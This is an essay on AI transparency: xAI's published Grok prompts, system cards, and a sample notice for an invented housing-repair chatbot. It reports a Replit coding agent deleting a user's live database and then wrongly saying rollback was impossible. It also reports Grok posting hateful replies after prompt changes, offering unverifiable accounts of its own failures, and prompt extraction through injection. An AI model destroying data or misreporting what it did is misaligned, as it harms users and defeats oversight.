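On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X. The bot then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated topics. xAI called the change unauthorized and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The statement gave the time of the change but not how long it lasted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process.

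xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and it put Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI would publish a changelog too. It also recalls an episode in February, when an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed that change once users began pointing it out, which is a good argument for letting outsiders look.

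*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the published text instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical". A user who knows this can take it into account when Grok casts doubt on a well-documented fact. But nobody can tell from reading an instruction how strongly the model will respond to it. Anthropic had to remove lines from Claude Code's prompt and rerun its evaluations to find the one that hurt performance.

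In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler. Readers of the GitHub page where xAI publishes Grok's prompts found a recently added instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction, as The Decoder reported in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Publishing the prompts appeared to have helped outsiders explain the replies.

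xAI's own explanation, which it posted on July 12, was different. An update to code upstream of the bot had been live for about 16 hours and had added a set of retired instructions to what the model received. Some of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause. It removed the old code and promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

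If xAI's account is right, the published prompt was the text it meant to send, but its software added retired instructions that caused the failure. In that case, people who read the public prompt probably blamed the wrong line, because the retired instructions would not have been in it. Nobody outside xAI could check either explanation. xAI could fix this by attaching a short code to every reply, computed from the exact instructions just before they reach the model. Anyone could then compare it with the code for the published file, and a mismatch would have shown up with the first bad reply.

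### Asking the chatbot what went wrong

Many people skip the documents and ask the chatbot itself. This can sometimes help, because the model receives the system prompt and may be able to quote it. But it doesn't receive the code's update history, the server settings or, usually, other people's conversations. When someone asks why it failed, it writes a plausible answer based on its training and the text it has received. In Ines's session, the harness had deleted Claude's reasoning before the next request, so Claude had no record of the deletion.

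In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, then told him that he could not roll it back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The agent's answer was a guess about the software around it, and a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

Grok's explanations also confused people trying to report the facts. Shortly after the May change, Grok expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis murdered, then posted a reply blaming a May 14 "programming error". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* attributes that explanation to the company, but The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the change and Grok's expression of doubt were connected. Grok's explanation may have been right, but Grok could have picked it up from posts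 on X.

A product can do better by giving the model a tool that looks up the version, the settings and recent changes. The model would then answer from a record that the user could ask to see.

### Does anyone use these documents?

There is little direct evidence on whether readers understand system cards or instructions for use. *Model, System, and Dataset Cards*, a teaching page, cites research linking detailed model cards to as much as 29% more downloads, but people can download a model without understanding its limits. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues is more discouraging. Participants usually failed to notice what they couldn't learn from a chart, even when it came with a note on its meaning, which was much shorter than a system card.

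The length of these documents is therefore a serious objection to relying on them, and so is the pace at which the products change. At the release rates that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found for coding agents, a card revised every three months would fall 20 to 234 releases behind before each revision. Procope and colleagues see this problem and want to automate more of the work.

The security objection is weaker for most of the content. Attackers gain little from knowing that Codex has no network access by default, though they would benefit from knowing a fraud filter's exact rules. Procope and colleagues suggest giving different readers different levels of detail, which handles most cases where the details would help attackers. Secrecy also protects prompts less than companies might hope, because people have extracted them with *prompt injection*, text written to override a chatbot's instructions.

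The hardest objection to answer is that companies will produce paperwork nobody learns from, and Article 13 could easily have that result. Still, published documents can help people who never read them. Few Grok users will ever read Grok's prompts on GitHub, but the journalists and researchers who do can warn the rest. This is a reason to publish long, technical documents for specialists, but not to hand the same documents to tenants, patients or borrowers and treat them as informed.

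### A half-page notice

Here is what a short notice could look like for an invented product, a chatbot that takes repair requests for a housing association.

| Repair Helper | Notice for tenants, December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| What it does | It sorts your repair request by urgency and books a visit. It does not decide who pays. |
| How it works | An AI model reads your message and photos and gives an urgency score from 0 to 100. Other software books a same-day visit at 70 or above, and the next free appointment below that. Any message that mentions gas goes to our staff, whatever the score. |
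| Where it goes wrong | In October our staff reread 500 requests. The helper had treated 12 of the 60 urgent ones as routine, mostly slow leaks. It cannot see earlier repairs to your home. |
| What you can do | If you smell gas, leave the building and phone the emergency line. If your appointment seems too late, reply "person", and a member of staff will read your request within an hour. To find out why you got a date, ask staff and give your reference number. The helper cannot see its own records. |
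| What changed | November 18: we lowered the same-day cutoff from 75 to 70. More people get a same-day visit, and routine repairs take about a day longer. November 3: we switched to a new AI model. We have not yet repeated the October check. |

The notice leaves out the model's name, its benchmark scores and the prompt text, which the association can put on a linked page. It includes the cutoff because that determines who waits. It also states that the error figures come from the old model, so a tenant with a slow leak knows that the helper has often underrated leaks and that nobody has checked whether the new model does better. Software could fill in the date and the cutoff from the live settings to keep them current, but people would still have to reread requests to count the errors.

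The association should test the notice before relying on it. It could show 200 tenants a case in which a slow leak gets an appointment nine days away, give the notice to a random half, and ask everyone what they would do. If 60 of the 100 tenants with the notice would ask for a person, compared with 30 of the 100 without it, the notice works. If the numbers were 35 and 30, the difference could easily be chance, and the association would do better to change the software so that every leak goes to a person.
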